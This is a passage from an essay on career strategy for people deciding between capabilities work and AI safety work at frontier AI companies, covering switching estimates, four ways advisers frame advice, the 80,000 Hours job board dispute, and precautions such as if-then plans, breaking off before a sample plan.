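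If the skills from a capabilities job are worthless by the time someone switches, the plan needs a 52% chance of a switch with ten years left, the same as if the job had taught nothing, or 83% with only four years left. But automation could also make it harder for beginners to get safety jobs directly. If q also falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the ten-year figure falls to 31%. However, the same employers would probably be less keen to hire the person two years later, so p would fall as well.

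### The case for learning them anyway

The same figures show that automation is uneven. OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents were still weak at planning experiments and judging research, and people had to check their work closely because tasks that looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

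People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no single achievement in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks now is the best time to build taste, judgement and skills that complement AI. Todd gives the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. AI has made that part faster, yet more radiologists are employed than before. Todd expects most jobs to become more productive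 and better paid for a while, then to decline once AI can do all the work.

If that is right, a capabilities job is worth taking for what it teaches about directing and checking AI agents. A frontier company may be a very good place to learn this, because the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, which few beginners elsewhere could afford. Safety organisations could use the skill. Todd reports that METR has about 20 useful projects waiting but only enough engineers for two or three. However, OpenAI's figure covers all its researchers, and a junior may spend the day on tasks that someone else chose and an agent carried out.

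Staff already at AI companies may also be finding it easier to switch to safety work. The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved into that work. The company didn't report how many people moved, or how many of them had always intended to.

### When to switch

Because H is so uncertain, a shorter stay in capabilities looks better even if it teaches less. With four years left and c at 0.2, spending two years there to become twice as useful requires a 45% chance of switching. Spending one year to become 50% more useful requires 39%. For people with experience in operations, communications or policy, the best T may be zero, since Todd thinks they can move into work on AI risk within a couple of months.

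People already in capabilities jobs can ignore the years they have spent there and consider only what another year would add. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) told staff at AI companies to move immediately if their current project was no longer their best opportunity to reduce the risk. The model can be used to calculate how much more useful someone must become to justify staying another year. Suppose an engineer could switch today and do safety work worth 2 a year for four years, a total of 8. If she stays another year, she does 0.2 of harm and has three years left, so her safety work must be worth 2.73 a year to match that total, which means becoming 37% more useful in a single year. If she had only two years left instead of four, she would have to become more than twice as useful.

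## How should advice be framed for someone interested in AI but not committed to safety?

Many people who ask about careers in AI enjoy machine learning or want a well-paid job in a growing industry, and have never thought much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Unlike an engineer deciding whether to spend another year in capabilities before switching, they don't already want to do safety work.

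Someone who never planned to work on safety hasn't suffered value drift if they spend thirty years on a pretraining team, so an adviser can't hold them to a plan to switch. They may take a capabilities job whatever the adviser says, and in that case even a small increase in their chance of moving to safety later is a gain. They came for career help, so an adviser who wants to talk about extinction has to explain why it's relevant.

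Opinions on how to talk to people who are interested in AI but not committed to safety are based mainly on argument and advisers' experience. Some data show which messages change people's views, but almost none show what those people did afterwards.

### Outreach that attracts people to building AI

An adviser can't explain why AI might be dangerous without saying that it might become very powerful, and some listeners remember only the power. A student who hears that AI could soon do most of the world's research may see a threat or the best industry to join. Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022. Those who accepted the arguments for risk were quite likely to expect AGI, but expecting AGI was a weaker sign that someone accepted the arguments.

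Other listeners believe the warning and decide that careful people should build AI before careless ones do. This kind of worry helped start the leading companies. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and said the next year that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A few months later he emailed Elon Musk that nobody could stop its development, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly because they wanted a company more focused on safety.

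In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and founders have reasons to stress their nobler motives. Someone else might have started similar companies a little later. But the founders' own words are good evidence that people can take a warning about AI as a reason to build it.

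It can happen to employees too. Nick Joseph went into AI partly out of worry about superintelligence, and ended up leading pretraining at Anthropic.

The nearest data on ordinary students come from one-day workshops at three Australian secondary schools. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) found slightly more interest in AI careers after the workshops than before. In these workshops, "safety" meant deepfakes and privacy, and some classes had a lesson on AI careers instead. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody could match a student's answers before and after, and there was no comparison group. The result is only a hint that teaching people about AI's problems needn't put them off working on it.

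Some critics think that the safety movement has sped up AI by drawing attention to its economic potential. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours mentions this view and accepts that outreach can steer people into harmful work or put capable people off. It thinks these outcomes are much rarer than good ones, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

An invented example shows how much that admission matters. Suppose 100 students hear a talk about AI risk. Three who would have gone into capabilities choose safety instead, and five who would have become doctors or lawyers go into capabilities. If a year of safety work does 1 unit of good and a year of capabilities work does c units of harm, then each year the three add 3 units of good and prevent 3c of harm, while the five do 5c of harm. The talk does good overall if c is below 1.5. Organisers who later survey safety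 workers will miss the five. If one of the five founds an AI company, that person may have a larger effect than all the others combined.

### Four framings

Advisers can respond to this danger in several ways. The table compares four.

| Framing | What it assumes | Whom it may lose | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the risks first | People choose well once they understand the danger | People who came for job advice, or who distrust alarming claims | The listener remembers that AI will be powerful and wants to build it |
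| Give neutral career advice and mention safety as one option | People know their own aims, and an adviser shouldn't pick for them | People who would have cared about safety if someone had explained it | A serious warning looks like one more specialism |
| Give advice that depends on what the person comes to believe | People will form a view of the risk and act on it | People who want a straight answer | They settle on whichever view allows the job they wanted |
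| Decline to help with capabilities jobs | The work does harm, and an adviser who helps shares the blame | People who have already decided to take such a job | They take it anyway and stop talking to anyone worried about AI |

In its guide to frontier companies, 80,000 Hours heads its recommendation "it's complicated" and tells readers to judge the role and the company, and to be willing to leave if they conclude that the work is harmful. It also tells them that some people would never do work that speeds up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. But the guide is for people who want to reduce the risk from AI, so the conditions it sets are mostly about the job. With someone uncommitted, the adviser needs to start with what that person thinks about the risk.

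The case for declining to help appears mostly in forum arguments. One person called the AI industry evil and reckless, and wanted effective altruists to warn talented young people not to work in it. Someone replied that most effective altruists want AI to be developed safely, not stopped, because it could bring enormous benefits. An adviser who agrees with the first speaker can hardly help a student apply to a pretraining team, while one who agrees with the second has to look at the particular job.

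### What each adviser would tell one student

Lena is a third-year computer science student who enjoyed her machine-learning course and wants to work in the field. She knows some scientists think AI could destroy humanity, but she has read little about it. Many students are probably like her. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), only about 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree.

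Lena may be more worried about finding work. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), computer science students leaned towards agreeing that AI made them anxious about their careers, averaging 4.54 on a seven-point scale. Lena asks four advisers whether to apply for a junior engineering job at a frontier AI company.

The first adviser wants to talk about the risks before discussing any job. He explains that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems do what their makers intend, and that the job Lena wants would help build them. He gives her two articles by machine-learning researchers and suggests an introductory course. Lena finds this interesting but leaves without knowing whether to apply, and the deadline is Friday. She may also have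 concluded that the company she had in mind is building the most important technology in history.

The second adviser asks what Lena enjoys, how much she needs to earn and whether she would like research. She compares the job with a doctorate and with work at an ordinary software firm, and mentions that safety research is a small field that also uses machine learning. Lena gets the help she asked for, but the adviser describes safety as just another field a programmer might like, such as medical imaging or robotics. She doesn't mention that some well-informed people think the job itself could contribute to a catastrophe, which Lena would surely want to know.

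The third adviser spends ten minutes on the risk, including why some experts think it is small, and then gives advice for three cases. If Lena reads more and decides a catastrophe is a serious possibility, she should look first at fellowships and at jobs away from the frontier. If she decides it is very unlikely, she can choose an AI job as she would any other job. If she can't tell, a software job or a master's degree would teach her much the same skills while she makes up her mind. He urges her to do the reading before she has an offer, because a large salary would give her a reason to find the reassuring articles more convincing.

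The fourth adviser tells Lena, "I don't help people get capabilities jobs, because I think the work is dangerous," but offers to help with anything else, including academic machine learning. Lena has never heard anyone refuse, and may think about it for longer than she would about an article. Or she may decide that people who worry about AI are unfriendly and apply through the company's website. She would then have nobody outside the company to ask when she has doubts two years later.

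Conditional advice seems to suit Lena best because it answers her question, tells her about the danger and leaves her free to disagree. This judgement rests on argument, since nobody appears to have compared the four. The advantage also depends on her doing some reading, as a student who won't do any gets little more from the third adviser than from the second. A refusal makes more sense when someone already understands the risks and wants help with a job the adviser thinks is clearly harmful. Refusing that person withholds less information, and the adviser has less reason to expect that another conversation will change anything.

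In practice, the framings overlap. One adviser who has spoken to about 1,400 people starts by asking about their current job, their default plan and their need for money. The adviser later asks whether they find the arguments about existential risk convincing and what would change their mind. An adviser who asks in that order learns whether Lena would take the job anyway before deciding how much to say against it.

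### What changes people's minds

Many people who work on reducing catastrophic risks credit a programme or group with influencing them. In Coefficient Giving's survey of 329 people, effective altruism conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%) ranked just below university groups and 80,000 Hours. No other single author was above 5%. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's team for bringing people into the field, reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding among their top four influences.

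Bergal uses this to argue that fairly simple efforts can change people's careers, and that events may do so by making a career change feel like a real possibility. That may well be right, but the survey would have missed most people whom the same groups and events drew into capabilities work. Coefficient Giving also ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

One of Bergal's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether an influence led someone into safety or capabilities work. A student called Gabe received a book about existential risk when he arrived at Harvard, later ran the university's AI safety group, and then joined OpenAI after several people persuaded him to. Bergal includes him among people doing valuable work but doesn't say what his job there is, so someone counting outcomes couldn't classify him as either from that account.

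BlueDot's results have the same gap. In its guide to building the field, 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time safety jobs, but it doesn't say what the rest are doing. Those 1,000 would be most of the field as counted in 2025, so the figure probably uses a broader definition than that count did or includes many people who joined recently. The guide suggests that if the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join, they produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

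Gates's interviews are closer to Lena's situation, because the researchers hadn't asked for advice about safety. Nearly all came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Interviewers recorded whether 55 of them would consider working on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Others said it wasn't their problem or they had different skills. Many assumed that companies or governments were already dealing with it.

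Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are large effects for one conversation, but the researchers were describing their own changes to the project that had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. It's unclear from the summary how many of the new actions helped safety. Gates also asked sceptics less often whether they were interested in alignment, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates interest among researchers in general.

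Researchers seem to respond better to some introductions to AI risk than to others. In a pilot that Gates helped to run, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 researchers read or watched eight introductions. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers. Several disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear, and wanted more empirical evidence. Two introductions popular among effective altruists, including a talk by Joe Carlsmith, ranked lowest.

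People can like an article without agreeing that the danger is serious. One reader of the pilot noticed that some of the popular pieces said less about extinction, and worried that gentler introductions might lead people to work on topics that matter less for preventing it. A friendly article about the many open problems in machine learning could lead someone like Lena into a capabilities career.

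In a more rigorous test, however, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 AI experts one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts rated the same nine statements before and after, and the readings had no clear effect on their views. With fewer than 30 people per reading, the test could have missed a modest effect.

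Field also found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Learning the concepts might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to learn them.

A talk to a willing audience had a bigger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The event lasted about an hour and included a moderated conversation with counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI development continued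 largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

These two results are consistent if newcomers are easier to persuade than experts, in which case an hour with Lena could change her opinion a lot. But the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Everyone also answered the second survey right after the talk, so nobody knows how many were still as worried a month later, or whether any of the students turned down a capabilities job or applied for one.

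None of these studies followed people into their next job, compared the four framings, or recorded how many people a message drove away. They can help an adviser choose a clear article and avoid an irritating one, but they can't show which framing leads to more safety work.

### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

Most people who use a job board never speak to an adviser, so the listing may be the only advice they get. In 2023 a critic complained privately to 80,000 Hours that its board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some, such as IT support and product management, seemed to have little to do with safety. The board described its jobs as handpicked for tackling the world's most pressing problems. The critic guessed that more than half of its users knew little about why these companies worried safety researchers, and thought the listings should warn them.

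80,000 Hours removed one engineering job that looked more focused on capabilities than when it was first posted. The critic published the letter nine months after sending it, saying that little else had changed and now treating the guess about users as a fact, though nobody seems to have surveyed them. A forum user called Yonatan marked his separate criticism of the job board as mostly resolved in September 2023, after 80,000 Hours changed the board. 80,000 Hours had planned, among other changes, to make the organisations it thought most promising stand out visually.

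In February 2024 a member of its staff explained that the main reason for listing non-safety jobs at leading AI companies was that such a job could be the best step for some readers. The board was therefore recommending some capabilities jobs as training. That is defensible for readers who plan to switch to safety later. But someone like Lena, seeing the same job under the heading of AI safety, could easily think that the work itself made AI safer.

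The argument intensified in mid-2024, after Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and the company's exit agreements became public. One forum user asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, accepting that some people might do good there but thinking they would need more skill and background knowledge than a public job board could select for. The job board's manager replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe, and had already limited its listings to security and direct safety work. He didn't regard a listing as an endorsement, and argued that it's better to protect models from theft even at a reckless company.

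Several people doubted that readers would see the difference between listing a job and endorsing the employer. One suggested two lists, one for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and one for any job that might do good. Another thought it more honest to keep a single list of the best jobs and criticise employers harshly where it was deserved. A third doubted that anyone needed a job board to learn that OpenAI was hiring. On that view, a listing matters mainly when it persuades a hesitant person to apply, and it does so by associating the job with the board's good reputation.

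They also disagreed about how far to trust OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams. The manager relied on them but said he would change his mind if, for example, a team published no relevant safety research for about a year. The critic replied that the company had already broken its promise to provide computing power for safety, and that 80,000 Hours should judge for itself whether a job called alignment research actually was alignment research. During the exchange, the manager rewrote the notices on the listings to make them sound less like endorsements.

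The 80,000 Hours job board's policy is now stricter. Its page *OpenAI* states concerns about the company's safety record and recommends almost none of its jobs, with an exception for safety and security roles. The board applies a similar limit to other frontier companies, and it labels its 95 listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as safety, policy and security roles only.

This answers most of the complaint about capabilities jobs, but leaves open whether users understand the concerns. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that about 88% of users have clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, but those clicks don't show that users have heard the case against the employers.

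80,000 Hours now in effect uses two of the four framings. It declines to advertise capabilities jobs at these companies on its job board, but its guide gives conditional advice to people considering one. That division seems sensible, because a job listing has no room for the conditions a guide can explain. On its OpenAI page, it also invites anyone with an offer from the company to ask for advice, so a student who found the job somewhere other than the board can still get help.

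### Persuading without manipulating

An adviser manipulates someone by bypassing their judgement, for instance by hiding a fact they would want to know or by frightening them into a decision. Newcomers to a subject are especially vulnerable because they can't tell which claims experts dispute. Newcomers in the Harvard audience became more worried and more confident in their estimates after an hour in which one man made the main case. That may be a reasonable response to good arguments, but it also means an adviser can leave a student very sure of something the student has barely examined.

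One defence of outreach from 80,000 Hours is that it mostly prompts people to think about their careers without forcing them down a path, and that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. The second claim is less convincing for beginners, who can tell if an adviser has misunderstood what they enjoy, but not whether the adviser has exaggerated the chance of catastrophe or the number of safety jobs.

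The adviser should tell Lena how much experts disagree. The Harvard audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction was about 70% after the talk, while 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares point out that the questions differed slightly and that AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys. The adviser would mislead her by giving only the higher number, or by leaving out that even a 5% chance of extinction would be alarming.

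Research on which messages persuade people can itself become a problem. A reader of the reading-list pilot objected that it seemed to assume the arguments for AI risk were correct and only the framing needed work, and said effective altruists should find out why knowledgeable researchers disagreed with them. Gates had asked researchers about their objections in the interviews, and an adviser can use such findings honestly, for example to answer doubts a student is likely to have. It would be less honest to choose an article for its persuasiveness while knowing its argument is weak.

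Advisers should also be open about what they want. 80,000 Hours still lists junior jobs in global health and animal welfare, partly in the hope that people who take them will later use their skills to work on AI, while the employers presumably hope they will stay. 80,000 Hours has stated this aim publicly and plans to make it clearer on its job board, so applicants who don't share it can discount the advice. An adviser who recommends a capabilities job to Lena in the hope of bringing her into safety later should tell her so.

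Urgent or flattering claims are harder to judge because they may be true. 80,000 Hours made a page for viewers of one of its videos, partly aimed at people who work at a frontier AI company or expect to soon. It tells those already there that they have rare expertise and influence, which may soon disappear. This is fair to say to a senior researcher. But a graduate who hasn't started yet has little expertise or influence, and an adviser who said the same to Lena would be flattering her.

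Friendship can also change people's minds without argument. One researcher in Bergal's post joined a reading group on AI safety at Harvard, thought the members were extremely cool and made most of his close friends there. He also became more convinced as language models improved, which is a good reason to change one's mind. But worried friends can sway a newcomer just as relaxed colleagues can. Organisers can reduce this pressure by inviting informed sceptics and staying friendly with members who decide the danger is small.

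If an adviser thinks the job Lena wants could contribute to a catastrophe, he should tell her so once, clearly, and give his reasons, because avoiding the subject wouldn't be neutral. If she still wants to apply, he can refuse to help her, but he shouldn't invent obstacles or exaggerate the danger to stop her.

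## What precautions do advisers recommend, and do they work?

Some advisers accept that people worried about AI will take jobs at frontier AI companies, and tell them to keep friends outside the company, watch for changes in their role, save money and stay ready to quit. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who follow this advice are more likely to reach safety work. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other behaviour, in which people acted on their intentions more often after deciding exactly when and how they would act. Such plans help people who keep putting off something they still want to do, but do little once they no longer want to do it. Most of the precautions also do not reduce the harm from the capabilities work itself.

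### How the advice from 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours first published its guide to working at "leading AI labs", as it then called them, in June 2023. It thought that advancing capabilities was probably harmful in general, but that many roles doing so, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might even help. It also thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety. It guessed that it was right to recommend capabilities roles sometimes, but said it could easily change its mind.

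The 2023 guide warned against only a few kinds of work, such as marketing, fundraising and making very large training runs more efficient. It accepted even these for readers who felt "awesome" about the company. When one reader asked for help choosing between the companies, 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view.

By May 2024, 80,000 Hours had become more concerned because OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and then lost the struggle that followed, and several senior safety staff had resigned. That August it published a much more cautious version of its guide. The new guide extends the warning to most jobs at these companies, including design, human resources and operations, and drops the reassurance about junior capabilities roles. Its list of drawbacks no longer mentions how hard the jobs are to get, and now includes financial and social incentives that make it harder to think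 objectively.

In September 2026 the guide was still mostly the 2024 text. 80,000 Hours had made small edits, including a link to Joe Carlsmith's account of joining Anthropic, but the guide still described the companies as they stood in summer 2024 and suggested that very powerful AI might arrive within a few decades. Its advice about pay predates Anthropic's listing. The urgent advice that 80,000 Hours published in autumn 2026 therefore deserves more weight. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Its advice about these companies has become more cautious over time.

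### What each precaution guards against

| Precaution | What it guards against | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Keep friends and colleagues outside the company | Adopting colleagues' opinions without a good argument | Indirect data on who stays in effective altruism |
| Watch for changes in your role | Drifting into different work from what you agreed to do | Testimony that roles change, but nothing on whether watching helps |
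| Save money | Golden handcuffs | Argument, and one experiment on law students' financial aid |
| Stay ready to quit | Putting off the move | Argument, plus experiments on more specific plans |

80,000 Hours mainly advises staying in close contact with people who are trying to reduce AI risk and can help with difficult decisions. It warns readers not to end up talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. Researchers and engineers may also be able to spend some working time with a safety team.

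People with strong social ties to effective altruism were much less likely to drift away from it, which fits this advice. But people who care more about a cause also make more friends in it, so the friendships may partly be a sign of commitment. Friends in the field can also help someone get hired, because safety employers rely on recommendations from people they know. The other precautions do little for someone who wants to switch but can't get a job.

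People should start watching for changes in a role before their first day, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for something else. Once they are in the job, noticing a change is easier than objecting to it. 80,000 Hours tells employees to speak up but to be selective, since some complaints could hurt their chances of promotion. An engineer who is counting on a promotion to build career capital therefore has a good reason to stay quiet.

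The 2023 guide advised all readers to save enough to live on for at least 6 to 12 months. The current guide gives no figure. A year's living costs would get someone through a long job search, but would hardly make up for losing more than a million dollars in unvested shares. Keeping spending low enough to live on a nonprofit salary probably helps more, because someone who leaves can then keep their home and their children's school, even though they lose wealth.

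Readiness to quit is the vaguest of the four precautions. 80,000 Hours tells employees to keep asking themselves whether they could still switch, but it sets no date for answering and doesn't say what to do with the answer. It also thinks these jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Few people can judge this about themselves, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' negotiation experiment badly underestimated their own bias.

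### Questions to ask before accepting

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nick Joseph suggested that people considering a capabilities job because they think the work itself will do good ask staff how their capabilities work leads to a better outcome, and decide whether they agree. He also suggested putting the same question to the company's safety team and to safety researchers elsewhere. They should then look at the company's governance and past conduct, and ask whether they are confident it will still be acting on its stated plan in five years. Joseph also advises them to keep reconsidering and to get other people's opinions as they go.

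By asking these questions, applicants can spot a bad choice of employer before a salary and new friends make it harder to see. Answers from outside researchers are probably the most useful, because staff have already decided that the company is worth working for. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about managers, and tells applicants to look at a company's major commitments, such as large expenditures, as well as its statements.

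Joseph's example shows that the answers are hard to interpret. He felt better about his job after Anthropic's safety researchers helped his team before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, because he took their help as a sign that they also thought Anthropic should stay at the frontier. That is some evidence, but safety researchers who thought otherwise would have been less likely to join Anthropic.

Joseph also said there was no work at Anthropic he would refuse to contribute to. If he thought a project was bad for the world, he would write a document making his case to whoever was responsible, since someone else would do the work if he opted out. 80,000 Hours puts more weight on leaving. An engineer who plans to follow Joseph's approach should decide beforehand what to do if the company reads the document and continues the project anyway.

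Some guides recommend precautions that concern only the reader. A careers handout, apparently written for a course in about 2022, opens with an excerpt from Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* and then advises readers to put learning first when in doubt. It says they may do less good in their early years, which is acceptable as long as they feel confident that they won't drift away from their current intentions. It also advises applying mainly for internships in mainstream machine learning, because few internships focus on alignment.

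Confidence is a poor test, since most of the effective altruists who drifted in Savoie's sample were also confident. A better test would be something other people can check, such as having already finished a safety project or turned down money for the cause. In the Wisconsin study, what law students had done predicted their first jobs better than what they said they wanted.

### Do precautions answer the people who say not to go?

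Some advisers think no set of precautions is enough. The critic who tells every software engineer to stay away from frontier companies also advises against most safety jobs there, because much of that work makes it easier to keep scaling up models without solving the hard problems. The critic recommends policy organisations and independent evaluators instead, and advises people already at a frontier company to move. Zvi Mowshowitz objects specifically to capabilities roles. According to the host of Joseph's interview, Mowshowitz would rather have firm rules against such work than trust particular people or companies, and the skills and influence people hope to gain had not changed his mind.

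Outside friends and savings may protect an engineer from the pressures that the critic says distort what employees think and say, but they don't change how much her work speeds up AI. Choosing a less harmful role and being careful about what to publish do reduce that harm. 80,000 Hours advised employees in 2023 to consider whether publishing their research would cause hype and who should have access to the models they built.

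Some people hope to offset the harm by warning the public if they see something dangerous. The critic doubts that a newcomer could do this well. Companies are likely to share the most important information only with senior researchers, some of whom already say in private that they would speak out. A whistleblower can usually speak out only once, and may wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders.

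Precautions can still help by raising the chance of a switch. Doubling that chance, from 15–20% to 30–40%, would be a remarkable success. With ten useful years left and the moderate assumptions used earlier, it would make the plan to switch later better than looking for safety work straight away. The plan would still be worse with only four years left, or if a year of capabilities work does as much harm as a year of safety work does good.

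Precautions can be enough to justify taking the job for someone who thinks it does a little harm, but not for someone who agrees with the critic. They could also make things worse by reassuring people who would otherwise have turned the job down.

### Carlsmith's terms for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith published one of the most detailed accounts of someone setting conditions on a job at a frontier company. He left Coefficient Giving after about seven years of research there and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. His account is an example of careful terms, but because he took a safety role, it can't tell us whether precautions help people leave capabilities work.

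Carlsmith worried that working for an AI company would limit what he could say in public, so he negotiated terms before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval for writing that is specifically about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expects social pressure, confidential information and being busy to make public writing somewhat harder. If he can't do roughly the amount and kind he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

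He also plans to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. To protect his judgement, he intends to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views on AI. He saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions, so he didn't promise to keep his opinions from moving closer to his colleagues'. If he decides joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave, though he thinks he is more likely to leave for better work elsewhere.

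Only the publishing agreement is specific enough for someone else to check. The other terms have no date, no savings figure and no named person to enforce them. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race to build powerful AI, and one reader asked what conditions would justify that. His post doesn't list any, so it is unclear what he would do if that time came and Anthropic carried on.

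Carlsmith's account also records what he believed before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he was much more worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong aims than he thought was typical there, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. If he is much less worried in 2028, he and his readers can ask which argument or result changed his mind. One reader thought the post made a full case against working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently.

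A new graduate can write the same kind of record in an evening but would find the rest harder to copy, because Carlsmith had a reputation, a public body of work and another good job when he negotiated. He also has less need of an exit plan, since he was already doing the kind of work he wanted.

### Plans that name a time and an action

Psychologists have studied a more specific kind of plan, called an implementation intention, which takes the form "if this happens, then I will do that". An engineer who intends to move to safety work has only a goal until she makes such a plan, for example by deciding to send three applications on a certain Saturday morning.

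*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans. On average, the plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations, so the typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. The plans also helped people abandon failing courses of action, which is part of leaving a job. A later review of 642 tests found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome, with larger effects when people were highly motivated and rehearsed the plan.

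The wording of a plan seems to matter. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions* describes an experiment in which everyone agreed to do some tasks on a computer each Wednesday morning for four weeks and chose a time to start. Half wrote that they would do the tasks at that time, and half wrote that if it was Wednesday at that time, then they would do the tasks. The second group kept much closer to their schedule. A plan to "exercise more tomorrow" helps little, because the person still has to decide what to do and when.

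Most of this research concerns acts such as exercising, taking vitamins or booking a medical test, which people can do within days or weeks and without a job offer. The evidence for larger projects is weaker. *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997) found that people completed difficult goals about three times as often when they had made such plans, but the participants had chosen whether to make one, so those who did may have been more serious to begin with.

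If-then plans also had strong effects mainly when the person still wanted the goal, and they helped more with personal projects that matched people's own values than with those that came from social pressure. Such a plan is therefore a good remedy for an engineer who still worries about AI but keeps delaying the switch until after the next launch, though it won't do much for one who has come to think the worry is silly.

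### Pledges and penalties

Telling other people about the plan may not help. In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues asked 49 psychology students to write down two study intentions for the coming week. An experimenter read what half of the students had written and told the other half that their page would be thrown away. Students whose intentions nobody had read reported acting on each one on 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.9 days for students whose intentions the experimenter had read.

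Two further experiments measured what students did. Law students spent about four minutes less on practice cases when someone had noticed their intention to study. Among students strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists, those whose intention someone had noticed watched a therapy video for 28 minutes, compared with 39 for the rest, but this comparison involved only 13 people. In a fourth experiment, law students who told others what they intended to do already felt more like lawyers, which may explain the reduced effort.

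Someone who tells friends that she is "going into AI safety" may likewise start to feel like a safety researcher while she works in pretraining. But these were small experiments on students, and other research has found that public commitments can make people more consistent, especially when they expect to explain themselves. A promise to one person who will ask about it later may therefore help more than an announcement to a crowd.

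A commitment device goes further by adding a penalty for breaking the plan. For example, an engineer could sign an agreement to give away half her vested shares if she is still doing capabilities work after two years, which would directly reduce her reward for staying. But if the money goes to a charity she likes, she may see staying another year as generous. Giving it to a cause she dislikes would be a better penalty, though she might then refuse to sign.

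Nobody seems to have tried such a device on people who plan to leave AI companies. The closest evidence comes from the financial-aid lottery at New York University's law school, but that aid was meant to help students enter public-interest work, whereas the device would penalize people for staying in a job they had come to enjoy.

### A sample plan

Nadia is an invented engineer who will start a capabilities job at a frontier company on 11 January 2027. Her manager has promised her one day a week with the safety team. She spends $5,000 a month, and her friend Tom works at a safety nonprofit and owns no shares in her company. Before her first day she writes this:

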